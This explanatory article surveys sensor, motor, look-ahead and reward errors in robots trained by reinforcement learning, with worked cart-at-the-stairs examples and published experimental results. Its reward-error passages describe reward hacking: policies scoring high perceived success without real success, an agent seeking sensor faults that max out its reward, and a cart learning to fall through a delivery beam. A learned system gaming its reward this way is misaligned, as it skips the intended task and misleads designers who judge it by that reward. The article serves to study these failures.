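# Sensor, motor, look-ahead and reward errors in robots trained by reinforcement learning

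## Where can a robot trained by reinforcement learning go wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by trial and error. To train a walking robot, for example, the designer writes a rule that scores the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, rather than programming each step. This score is called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to collect as much of it as possible over time. Training produces a policy, which is a learned rule (usually a neural network) that turns the robot's observations into commands. Engineers have used the method to train four-legged robots that cross rough ground, arms that assemble parts and racing drones that beat human champions.

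Robots trained by reinforcement learning still fall over, drop things and run into obstacles. These failures can come from the sensors, the motors, how far ahead the policy or planner looks, or the reward used to train the policy.

### One cycle of the control loop

*Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, uses the example of a robot that returns table-tennis balls. The state consists of the positions and velocities of the ball and the robot's arm, along with anything else that affects what happens next, such as the ball's spin. The robot has no direct access to the state. Its cameras and joint sensors provide an observation, which the policy uses to compute a command, such as a torque for each motor. Amplifiers, motors and gears turn the command into a movement, which comes close to the command but seldom matches it exactly. The movement leads to the next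 state, the sensors take a new reading, and the cycle repeats, dozens of times a second on a fast robot.

During training, a program also computes a reward after each cycle. For table tennis, the reward could be a score for the success of the hit minus a deduction for the energy used. The learning algorithm changes the policy so that commands followed by high reward become more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the "environment" conventionally includes the robot's own motors, gears and sensors, because the policy cannot change them at will. A worn gearbox is therefore part of the environment, just like a slippery floor.

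### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of the loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took the model over from operations research and motivated it with a robot that navigates an office building. When this robot tries to move, it sometimes stays where it is or goes too far. A corridor sometimes looks to it like a corner. In the notation of Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of how skills learned in simulation transfer to hardware, a POMDP has seven parts:

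- S, the set of states s, which covers every possible configuration of the robot and its surroundings;
- A, the set of commands a that the policy can issue (the literature calls them actions);
- T, the transition dynamics, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that command a in state s leads to state s′;
- R, the reward function, where R(s, a) is the reward for command a in state s;
- Z, the set of observations z;
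- O, the sensor model, where O(z | s) is the probability that the sensors deliver observation z when the true state is s;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and command, so that earlier history adds nothing for anyone who knows the present state in full. The aim of learning is a policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

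J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ and a₀, a₁, a₂ are the states and commands at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible chance outcomes. Because γ is below 1, the sum stays finite for any bounded reward, however long the robot runs. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that J is also the expected total reward of a run that has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step. On a robot that issues 50 commands a second, a reward one second away keeps 61% of its weight if γ = 0.99, but only about 0.5% if γ = 0.9. A designer can also use a finite horizon, which counts only the rewards of the next H steps.

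The policy receives the observation z and never the state s, so a single observation may not be enough to choose a good command. The ideal policy acts on a belief, a probability for each possible state, computed from all past observations and commands. In an example by Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands in a row of four squares. The third is the goal and the others look alike. A command to go east works nine times in ten and otherwise moves the robot west, but the robot stays where it is if the move would take it off the end of the row. The robot starts on one of the three ordinary squares, each equally likely, goes east and does not see the goal. The correct belief is now 10% for the first square and 45% each for the second and fourth. If the robot goes east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 74%. Policies for real robots seldom compute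 beliefs exactly and usually work from a compact set of features extracted from camera images and from proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body.

The model thus includes unreliable sensors and motors from the start, and they need not cause a failure. If O and T describe the unreliability correctly during training, the best policy allows for it, for example by keeping a wider margin or taking a second look. The robot can fail if its hardware behaves differently from the O and T used in training, or if its policy lacks the memory or margin that the uncertainty requires.

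### Four places for an error

A sensor error is a failure caused by an observation that misrepresents or omits part of the state. For instance, depth cameras' measurements become less certain with distance, and the cameras lose data at the boundaries between objects. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, many simulators represent such flaws as simple random noise of constant strength, so a policy trained in one of them is not exposed to their real pattern.

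In a motor error, the executed movement differs from the commanded one, so the robot can fail even with a perfect observation and a sensible command. The torque a motor can deliver depends on the battery's voltage, so if the voltage drops under load, every joint weakens when the most torque is needed. Firmware between the policy and the motor can have a similar effect when it smooths the command or caps the current. In the POMDP, these errors change the transition function T, so the same action a in the same state s now leads to a different next state s′.

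A look-ahead error occurs when the policy or planner gives too little weight to later consequences or predicts them wrongly. A planner is a program that computes several possible futures while the robot runs and picks the command that starts the best one. A policy becomes short-sighted if γ is too small, as Kober and colleagues warn, and a planner becomes short-sighted if its horizon is too short. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes one typical fault of model-based methods, in which the prediction model is accurate over one step but far off over many because each step starts from the previous step's mistake.

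The last place a robot can go wrong is the reward. The true reward expresses what the designers want the robot to achieve, and the observed reward is the number that the learning algorithm receives. Reward corruption is any difference between the two, in either direction and from any cause, and a reward error is a failure that results from it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) starts from the premise that no real-world reward function is perfect and builds a formal model of learning from corrupted rewards. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a model that reasons over video supplies the only reward for robots that learn while doing their tasks. In some failures, perceived success was high but true success was low, which is characteristic of reward hacking (getting a high observed reward without doing the intended task). In others, perceived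 success was also low, and the reward was too weak a signal to learn from.

### Training and deployment

These errors do not all act at the same time. Most robots learn first and then work with a frozen policy, one that is no longer updated. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robot company Figure, describes a walking controller that gathered years of simulated experience in a few hours and then moved to the physical humanoid without further tuning. A policy can also be frozen after learning on hardware. The robots in *RL-100* (2025) practised in the real world, and one system then worked for seven hours in a shopping mall without retraining.

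Corrupted rewards mainly affect a robot while it is learning, because a frozen policy normally receives no reward. Often the reward could not be computed on a physical robot anyway, since rewards in simulation may use data the robot lacks, such as an exact record of every collision. Planners are a partial exception, because some of them evaluate a reward function while the robot runs, and a wrong reward can then immediately lead to bad plans. Otherwise, the robot keeps the behaviour it learned from the corrupted reward, even when its sensors and motors work properly. Training with too small a discount factor has a similar lasting effect. Sensor and motor errors, by contrast, can begin at any time, even if the policy passed every test the day before.

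Some recent systems keep learning after deployment. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that share one policy and improve it from their own attempts and from human interventions. The policy averaged 95% success on eight real-world tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extended shared updates during deployment to training fleets of up to 96 robots. A corrupted reward is a continuing hazard for such robots because the next update can build the error into the policy. Most existing systems, however, learn entirely offline, in a simulator or from a fixed set of data, according to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026).

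### The gap between simulation and reality

Simulation is popular because trial and error on hardware is slow, expensive and hard on the hardware. A simulator can run thousands of robots in parallel, and none of them breaks. But every simulator simplifies. Real links bend, real joints have play, and contact between surfaces is too complicated to compute in full at speed. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated and the real POMDP the reality gap. They separate it from the performance gap, which is the difference in return for one given policy:

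performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The reality gap, the set of differences between simulation and the real world, never closes completely, but a policy that tolerates those differences can perform equally well in both. However, a learning algorithm searches for whatever earns reward. If a flaw in the simulated physics earns reward, the policy may come to depend on it and fail on the real robot.

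The drop in performance from simulation to a physical robot can vary widely between robots. *RESET* (2026) ran the same fixed programs in both settings. A two-armed Franka robot succeeded in 96% of simulated trials and 95% of real ones. The Unitree G1, a humanoid, succeeded in 84% of simulated trials but 33% of real ones on the same four tasks. The programs were apparently not policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the figures only illustrate how large the gap can be.

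Further learning on the real robot can also make a policy worse. In more than a hundred training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, As and colleagues studied what happens when a policy from simulation goes on learning on hardware. Their algorithm uses a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward of each command. A critic trained in simulation can overrate some commands under the real dynamics. The policy then shifts towards those commands, the robot enters situations that the critic's training covered even less well, and the estimates get worse. As this repeats, the policy can lose its skill. The team remedied this by keeping earlier data in the training mix and updating the policy more slowly than the critic.

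### One fall, four causes

A simple case shows how different errors can end in the same accident. A delivery cart drives at 1 m/s towards the edge of a staircase. Its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, here 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m. The policy brakes when the distance sensor reads 0.30 m to the edge, so the healthy cart stops with 5 cm to spare. (Delays are left out for the moment.)

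If the sensor reads 0.10 m too far, the edge is only 0.20 m away when the sensor shows 0.30 m. The cart needs 0.25 m to stop, so it goes over the edge.

If the sensor is accurate but the brakes deliver only 60% of the commanded force, the deceleration drops to 1.2 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 0.42 m. The policy still brakes at 0.30 m, as it learned to do, so the cart falls.

A different controller in place of the policy can illustrate the look-ahead error. It predicts the cart's path 0.2 s ahead at the current speed and brakes once that path crosses the edge. At 1 m/s, it starts braking 0.20 m from the edge, which is too late to stop in time. The sensor and brakes work properly, and the prediction is correct for the 0.2 s it covers, but it would have to cover at least 0.25 s to leave enough room.

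For the reward error, suppose the designers reward the cart for deliveries and count one whenever something interrupts a light beam just past the edge. A cart that falls through the beam scores a delivery. If the fall carries no penalty in training, for example because the simulator puts the cart back at the start, the policy may learn to drive over the edge.

| Condition | Braking starts at | Distance needed | Result |
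| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy cart | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | stops 0.05 m before the edge |
| Sensor reads 0.10 m too far | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | crosses the edge at 0.45 m/s |
| Brakes give 60% of the force | 0.30 m | 0.42 m | crosses the edge at 0.53 m/s |
| Controller predicts only 0.2 s ahead | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | crosses the edge at 0.45 m/s |
| Beam past the edge counts as a delivery | never | 0.25 m | crosses the edge at 1 m/s |

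All four errors leave the cart at the bottom of the stairs, so its final position doesn't show which one occurred. A video of the fall would only partly help, because the sensor error and the look-ahead error produce exactly the same motion. Telling them apart requires a record of the sensor's readings and the controller's commands.

### A working classification

The division into four classes is a convenience, and other papers divide errors differently. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) distinguishes two sources of error. Representational errors, or blind spots, come from being unable to observe something critical to the task. Execution errors occur when the actor understands the world correctly but still acts wrongly because of slow reactions, lack of practice or noise. This scheme has no separate category for an actor that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.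 *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) is far more detailed, with 36 failure types and 15 failure outcomes drawn from prior studies and recorded robot runs. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list nine challenges, one of which covers delays in sensors, actuators and rewards. The four classes used here are useful because each concerns a different part of the loop and so calls for a different kind of repair.

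These kinds of error can overlap. If a sensor error delays the cart's camera image by 0.1 s, the edge is 0.10 m closer than it appears. If the image arrives on time but a motor error makes the brakes respond 0.1 s late, the cart follows the same path over the edge. Wear in a motor is a motor error because it changes the executed movement. It is also a case of partial observability, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat it, because the robot usually has no sensor for wear. Sensor faults can also become reward faults. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that comes to prefer states in which a sensory error produces the maximum reward reading.

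Reward and look-ahead errors can be just as hard to separate. Suppose that the cart receives ten commands a second, gets 1 point for crossing the misplaced beam, and loses 5 points for damage from the fall two seconds later. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty counts for about 4.1 points when the cart crosses the beam, so the best policy keeps the cart on the landing. With γ = 0.9, the penalty counts for about 0.6 points, so the cart gains by falling. The designers could blame either the beam or the discount factor, because correcting either would prevent the fall.

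Finally, two errors that are harmless alone can cause a failure together. The policy allows 0.30 m for braking. If the sensor reads 0.04 m too far, the cart starts braking with 0.26 m left, which is still enough. If the brakes work at 90% of their force, the cart needs 0.28 m to stop, which is also within the allowance. With both faults, the cart needs 0.28 m but has only 0.26 m, so it falls.

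## What happens when the sensors mislead the policy?

The cart at the staircase made a single decision, to brake. But when a robot keeps correcting its movement, a wrong reading changes the movement, which changes the next reading. The harm then depends on how the error develops over time as well as on its size.

### Seven kinds of sensor error

Suppose a cart should stay 1.00 m from a wall. Every 0.1 s it reads the distance and moves by half the difference between the reading and 1.00 m, forward if the reading is too large and back if it is too small. It starts at 1.20 m and, with a working sensor, soon settles at 1.00 m.

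| Error | Example | What the cart does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Each reading is off by a random amount, typically 3 cm | Jitters by about 1.7 cm around the right place |
| Constant bias | Every reading is 10 cm too large | Settles at 0.90 m |
| Drift | The excess grows by 1 cm with each reading | Creeps into the wall in about 10 s |
| Stuck reading | The reading stays at 1.20 m | Drives into the wall in 1.2 s |
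| Delay | Each reading is 0.3 s old | Swings back and forth, more widely each time |
| Dropout | A missing reading arrives as zero | Backs away as if it were touching the wall |
| Occlusion | A box blocks the sensor's view | Keeps 1.00 m from the box |

Noise does the least harm here because successive errors partly cancel, while a constant bias never does. Bias and drift are also hard to notice, because the cart moves until the reading looks right. In the drift example, the reading holds steady at 1.02 m while the cart creeps into the wall. With a sensor delay of 0.2 s, the swings die out, but at 0.3 s they grow, because the cart keeps correcting an error that it has already corrected.

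Attackers can cause sensor errors on purpose, but ordinary terrain also causes many. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) walked the four-legged robot ANYmal through mountains, forests, caves and cities. A reflective metal floor appeared in the robot's terrain map as a trench, and overhanging branches appeared as tall obstacles. Stereo cameras could not measure depth in snow, which left the map empty. When the feet slipped, the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, which made the map drift too.

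A robot's own movement can also hide what it needs to see. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to jump over gaps. The network's uncertainty about the terrain rose sharply mid-jump because the edge of the gap had left the camera's view.

When an error begins also matters. In *LIBERO-MAX*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) change the scene or the sensors partway through a task. In one experiment they moved a camera, which acts like a constant bias. A pretrained policy called X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of 1,000 cases with the original camera position, 12.4% when the camera moved as the arm neared the object, and 1.3% when the camera had moved before the start. In 516 of the failed runs in this last condition, the arm never came within 18 cm of the object. Another policy, HiMem-WAM, lost at most four percentage points in either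 condition, so sensitivity to the same error varies greatly between policies.

### When different states look alike

A broken sensor gives wrong values, or none, for something the policy learned to use. With a missing sensor, by contrast, the robot never had the information, so two states that differ only in what that sensor would measure produce the same observation.

For example, a robot might navigate with a laser scanner whose beam passes through clean glass. It reaches a doorway that is open on 95% of visits and closed by a glass door on the rest. Driving through the open doorway earns 1 point, hitting the glass loses 10, and waiting earns nothing. The scanner readings are the same in both cases, so a policy without memory must treat them alike. If it always drives, it earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points per visit. If it always waits, it earns 0, and a random mixture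 falls in between. A robot that could detect the glass would wait only when the door was closed and earn an average of 0.95.

More training cannot close this gap, but memory can if an earlier observation differed between the two states, perhaps because a camera captured the door handle from further back. Otherwise, the robot needs another sensor, a safe way to test the doorway, or help.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) took the last of these routes. Its motivating example is a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances. A road with an ambulance and a road without one look the same to the car's policy, so the car drives on when it should pull over. The paper defines a blind spot as a state, as perceived by the agent, that corresponds to at least one real situation where the learned action is unacceptable.

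The method trains a model to predict blind spots, using labels from an oracle, a person or system that perceives the full state. The oracle can demonstrate the task or correct the agent as it acts. One "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot, but any number of "acceptable" labels leaves some doubt, since the dangerous situation may not have come up yet. Demonstrations are harder to interpret, because an action that differs from the oracle's may still be fine. A statistical procedure therefore estimates how unreliable the labels are and combines them into one label per state. A classifier then extends the labels to unvisited states. This last step works only if the hidden danger correlates with something the agent perceives, such as the size of a vehicle.

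The team tested the method in two simple video games, with a simulated oracle and no robot. In one of the games, Catcher, the classifier scored 0.99 on unseen states when the oracle labelled randomly chosen states. The score runs from 0 to 1 and drops for both missed blind spots and false alarms. But people would find it unnatural to label random states, and when the labels came from demonstrations or corrections instead, the score fell to between 0.45 and 0.48.

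In a version of Flappy Bird with two pipe materials that the agent could not distinguish, an agent that never asked for help scored about −319, and one that always asked scored about 13. An agent that used an imperfect predictor trained on corrections asked 21% of the time and scored −147, closing about half of that gap. A variant trained on demonstrations by a more lenient oracle labelled the starting states as safe, then flew into danger without asking. It scored −373, worse than never asking.

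### Training with noise and missing sensors

A simple defence against broken sensors is to corrupt the observations during training. The reward still depends on the true state, so training reinforces commands that work despite the errors. Randomised simulation applies the same idea to the robot's physics.

*CAP* (2026), a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid, trains on simulated depth images corrupted in five ways: random noise, isolated false pixels, covered patches, gaps along the edges of objects, and missing frames. The corruption gets worse as the policy improves. Part of the network also learns to reconstruct the clean image, which the simulator can supply. In simulation with heavily corrupted images, the policy succeeded in 97.9% of trials on average across stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles, compared with 89.2% for a version trained without the gradually increasing noise. However,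 Hiking, a different policy that lacks the reconstruction step, reached only 47.6% after training with the same noise, which suggests that exposure to noise does not guarantee robustness if the network has no good way to use what remains of the image.

Masking removes whole sensors at random during training. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (Peri, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reinforcement learning. For each batch of training data, the algorithm picks a random group of sensors, but never all of them, and drops each one in the group with a set probability. For joint sensors and similar measurements, the policy also receives a flag that is 1 if the sensor is present and 0 if it is not. The flag distinguishes a failed sensor from a joint whose angle really is zero. For cameras, the algorithm leaves the image out, and the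 network processes whatever images remain.

The hardware test used Cassie, a two-legged robot that walked without cameras. The team disabled sensors in its shins and in the tarsus, the segment below the shin. An ordinary policy received zeros in place of the lost readings and could not walk if a shin sensor failed. With one tarsus sensor disabled, it took 12 to 13 seconds to cover 2.43 m, up from its usual 8 seconds. The masked policy kept walking in every condition, even with all four sensors disabled. With failed sensors, it covered the distance in 7.7 to 9.3 seconds, slightly faster than the 9.7 seconds it would have taken at the commanded speed. Each figure is the average of only two trials.

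In simulation, Peri and colleagues compared masking with a network that guessed the missing values from the ten previous states. The guesses helped, but less than masking did. The team suspects that the errors build up because a bad guess leads to a bad command, which takes the robot into states where the guesses are even worse. On simulated arms that had lost all but one camera image, masked policies kept 70–80% of their normal performance on average.

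The method requires something else to identify the failed sensor first. The team also never disabled the sensors on Cassie's motorised joints, which the underlying controller needs.

Masking also discourages a policy from relying too much on its best sensor. In *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025), a four-legged robot used its own depth camera and a remote one. A policy trained without disconnections depended so much on the remote camera that the robot failed on a downward step when the signal dropped. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) reported a similar pattern in simulation. Without masking, the model performed very well on complete data but reconstructed the robot's state poorly when data were missing. Its developers chose to hide 75% of the data in the first training stage and 50% in the second.

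### Memory over past observations

A policy with memory can make up for a missing reading with earlier ones. Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, studied this in simulation, both mathematically and by experiment. They derived an upper bound on the reward that a policy loses on average when sensors drop out:

expected loss ≤ L_Q · L_π / (1 − γ) · Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ) · hᵢ

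Here uᵢ is the share of time that sensor i works, and hᵢ is the average size of its reading. L_π measures how much the policy's commands change when the readings change, and L_Q measures how much the future reward changes when the commands change. γ is the discount factor. The bound on the loss is therefore smaller for a smooth policy, whose commands change little when one reading vanishes. The derivation assumes that sensors fail independently of the robot's state. Occlusion breaks this assumption because whether something blocks a camera's view depends on where the robot is.

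The team trained policies by reinforcement learning on four simulated bodies. Sensors failed individually and in groups, as they would if they shared a cable, and each worked about 61% of the time. The policy that used a transformer, a network that can look up individual past observations, had the highest median return on all four bodies. Networks that compress the past into a running summary did at best slightly better than a policy without memory, and often did worse.

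The failures in this experiment were brief, though. A failed group had a 90% chance of recovering at the next step, so the test resembles intermittent dropouts more than a long outage. During a long outage, the policy's memory becomes outdated. *CAP* uses a network to predict the terrain from earlier images, and its predictions can diverge from the real ground if the camera stays blind on unfamiliar terrain. *RoboDreamer* (2026) prepares a humanoid for outages by hiding its most recent observations during training, so the policy has to use older observations to produce a short sequence of commands.

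### Choosing between vision and proprioception

When their cameras fail, legged robots can still feel the ground through their joints, but a robot that relies on feel alone must touch an obstacle before it can react. Miki and colleagues wanted the speed of vision without depending on it, so they trained their controller in two stages. First, a teacher policy learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with exact knowledge of the terrain. Then a student policy learned to imitate the teacher's commands using only proprioception and a terrain map full of gaps and errors. The student has a memory and learned how much to rely on the map at each moment.

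On hardware, the student reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier controller without vision began to fail at 20 cm. The student walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice as fast as the earlier controller. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes without a fall, although the robot stopped for a battery change and a detached shoe. The team also placed a foam block in the robot's path. The block registered as solid on the sensors but gave way underfoot, and the student revised its internal estimate of the terrain as the robot met it.

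Wang and colleagues then tested a stricter design on a Unitree Go2 robot, with a policy that either uses the camera image or ignores it. They trained a teacher policy with reinforcement learning, sometimes making it walk without terrain data. The student policy imitates the teacher and has a gate, a small network that scores the image's reliability from 0 to 1. The gate blocks the image when the score drops below 0.5 and readmits it only when the score reaches 0.8, which prevents rapid switching.

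The team covered the camera, dazzled it with a flashlight, waved a mirror in front of it, and blurred its images, blanked them or added noise to them. The robot succeeded in 173 of 180 trials, but this somewhat overstates the method's reliability because the commanded speed was zero in a third of the trials. All seven failures happened while the robot was moving on stairs, where it succeeded in 53 of 60 trials. Five of the seven involved motion blur, possibly because a blurred image still looks like terrain and so may be harder to reject than a black one.

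In simulated tests with severely corrupted images, the full system succeeded in 95–100% of trials on ordinary rough ground, slopes and stairs. Without the gate, success ranged from 73% to 96%. Without a teacher whose training included blind walking, the robot never succeeded. The gate missed 3% of corrupted images of the kinds used in its training, but 24% of those with two kinds of corruption absent from its training, stripes and elliptical reflections.

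Ignoring the whole image discards any parts that are still usable. *CAP* instead repairs partly corrupted images and gives them to the policy along with proprioception. In simulation with heavy corruption, *CAP* nearly always crossed platforms, gaps and hurdles, while a comparison policy that switched between vision and blind walking never did. However, that policy had trained with only mild sensor noise.

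The physical G1 completed 20 of 20 trials with a clear camera, 19 of 20 with a partly covered one, and 5 of 20 with a fully covered one. All five successes with the fully covered camera were on stairs, which the robot can feel its way up. It failed every fully covered trial on platforms, gaps and mixed courses. A network can reconstruct part of an image from the rest, but proprioception cannot detect a gap before the robot reaches it. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), deleting points from the depth data did not hurt a legged robot's performance, but the robot struggled to climb high obstacles when its upper front camera was disabled.

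### Repairing images before they reach the policy

Engineers can also clean up camera images without retraining the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on X-VLA in 300 simulated cases. They compared three strategies: leaving the images alone, always restoring them, and restoring them only when a quality check detected a problem. They ran every case twice under each strategy, once with corrupted images and once without, for a total of 1,800 runs. In the corrupted runs, noise and black rectangles appeared in the images as the arm approached the object, and stayed there. The restoration filled in the black areas from their surroundings and smoothed out the noise.

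| Strategy | Success without corruption | Success with corruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No restoration | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Always restore | 68.3% | 47.3% |
| Restore when quality drops | 67.0% | 47.7% |

Both kinds of restoration recovered about a quarter of the loss. The quality check had no proven advantage under corruption, where the difference was 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.3 to 4.0). This is unsurprising because the check flagged every image set the policy received after the corruption began, so both strategies then did the same work. The check could have helped on clean images if constant restoration had damaged them, but constant restoration caused no measurable harm there. The check did reduce computing time on clean images from 15 ms to 9 ms per query.

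The team used X-VLA as released. This vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the numbers may not apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### What robustness costs when the sensors work

The cart at the staircase could tolerate a sensor that reads up to 0.10 m too far if it braked at 0.35 m instead of 0.30 m. But it would then stop 10 cm from the edge instead of 5 cm even when the sensor is working properly. A policy that can tell when a sensor is unreliable needs to be cautious only at those times, rather than always.

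In several experiments, protecting the policy against sensor errors did not noticeably worsen its performance when the sensors worked. In simulation, *CAP* succeeded in 99.6% of trials with clear images, whether or not its training had included the gradually increasing noise. Wang and colleagues' gate wrongly rejected only 0.4% of clean images during simulated parkour. With all sensors working, Cassie's masked policy finished its course in 10.1 seconds, which put it closer to the commanded speed than the ordinary policy. Training did take more computing time. Peri and colleagues measured an average increase of 72% across the policies that also learned a model of their environment, or 27% excluding one simulated walker that accounted for much of the increase.

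In tests by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues, the policy without memory often had the highest return when all sensors were working, because the current observation already contained all the information it needed.

Randomly hiding inputs during training can make a robot's policy worse. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot by imitation on six tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a zipper. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials. A policy trained with the images, the instruction or the motor currents randomly hidden succeeded in only 4 of 30, even with every input available. The team then trained a policy by hiding whichever input it currently relied on most, and added a term to the training objective that encouraged it to spread its attention. This version succeeded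 in 15 of 30.

The team next set a 10% chance of removing all camera images each time the policy planned its next movements. The ordinary policy fell to 2 successes in 30, while the targeted version stayed at 15. The totals combine tasks with very different results. With all inputs available, the targeted version never closed the zipper in five attempts, while the ordinary policy closed it three times.

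## What happens when the motors do not do what the policy ordered?

A robot whose sensors all work can still fall if a joint moves too weakly, too late or not at all. The fault appears in the observation only as a joint that is not where the command should have put it.

### From a command to a movement

Policies for legged robots usually output a target angle for each joint, often 50 times a second. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then turns each target into a torque:

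τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the measured joint angle and q̇ is the joint's speed. The stiffness K_p acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the damping K_d slows the joint down. The motor produces the torque, the gearbox multiplies it, and the limb pushes against the ground or an object. How far the joint moves depends on how hard the ground or object pushes back.

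*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) sets K_p to 300 N·m per radian for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. If one of these joints needs 30 N·m to hold a leg still, the formula yields that torque only when the joint is 0.10 rad (about 6°) away from its target, so even a healthy joint settles slightly short. A policy can learn to compensate by aiming a little further, but a fault changes how much further it needs to aim.

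| Error | Where it enters | What the joint does under the 30 N·m load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | Settles 0.10 rad short of the target |
| Delay of 0.04 s | Computer, network or firmware | Follows a target that is two commands old |
| Half the torque | Motor | Settles 0.20 rad short |
| Torque limit of 25 N·m | Motor or its electronics | Gives way, wherever the target is |
| Overheating | Motor | Works normally until the protection cuts in |
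| Power loss | Motor or its supply | Swings freely |
| Friction of up to 6 N·m | Gearbox | Stops anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12 rad short |
| Backlash (play) of 0.02 rad | Gearbox | Slips by 0.02 rad when the load changes direction |
| Locked joint | Gearbox | Stays where it is, whatever the target |

The usual model of a weak motor multiplies the commanded torque by an efficiency k between 0 and 1:

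τ_executed = k · τ_commanded

A healthy motor has k = 1 and a motor without power has k = 0. For values in between, the PD controller compensates for part of the fault. If a joint needs 30 N·m and k = 0.5, the leg sags until the controller commands 60 N·m. This works only while the motor has torque to spare. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes a policy that often drives the motors to their maximum torque, such as when climbing onto a 0.9 m platform. A motor at 90% strength might go unnoticed on flat ground but still cause a fall during such a climb.

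The efficiency model does not cover a locked joint, which resists movement whatever the command, or an actuator that is stuck on. For a floating robot with eight thrusters, *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) adds a second term, δ: applied thrust = s · commanded thrust + δ. A thruster with a valve jammed open has a positive δ and pushes even when the command is zero.

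### Commands that take effect late

The cart that should stay 1.00 m from a wall now has a sensor with no delay, but each command takes effect two steps late. The sensor reads 1.20 m. The right new command is to do nothing if the two commands still waiting to take effect will move the cart 0.20 m forward, and to go forward if they will not move it at all. The reading is the same in both cases, so a policy that receives only the reading cannot choose correctly in both.

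This breaks the Markov assumption, because with a delay of Δ steps, the next state depends on the command issued Δ steps ago instead of the present one. The remedy is to add the pending commands to the state:

x_t = (s_t, a_{t−Δ}, …, a_{t−1})

At each step, the oldest command in the list takes effect and the newest joins the end, so the next enlarged state x_{t+1} depends only on the current one, x_t, and the new command a_t. This restores the Markov property, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. If the observation is delayed instead of the command, the enlarged state combines the same list with the last state that arrived, s_{t−Δ}. The policy can then estimate the present state from that old state and the commands issued since, as *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains.

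The list makes learning harder because the number of enlarged states grows exponentially with the delay. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) defines the enlarged set of states as S × A^Δ, so with ten possible commands and a delay of five steps, each original state becomes 100,000 states. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes methods that instead compress the history into a short learned summary. The list must also be at least as long as the longest delay. If the delay varies, the policy cannot be sure which commands have already taken effect.

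The policy's computing time also causes delay. A common workaround is to repeat the last command until the next one is ready, which can hurt performance when the surroundings change quickly, according to *RT-HCP* (2025).

### Motors that overheat

Overheating develops far more slowly than the other errors. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* that a legged robot's long walk often ends because a few joint motors overheat while the battery still has charge. A reward based on the current temperature would teach the policy little, because motors warm up too slowly for the algorithm to connect the heat with the commands that caused it.

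The team solved this by predicting the temperature each motor would settle at if the robot kept walking in the same way. The prediction depends on the average squared torque and the joint speed, so it responds within a single gait cycle. The reward penalises the highest predicted temperatures, and the policy learns to produce less heat and spread it over more motors, without receiving any temperature readings. The team demonstrated this on a Unitree Go2. Their thermal model, fitted to two runs of one robot, predicted the temperatures of all twelve motors with an average error below 1°C, even on other Go2 robots and with other gaits, loads and speeds.

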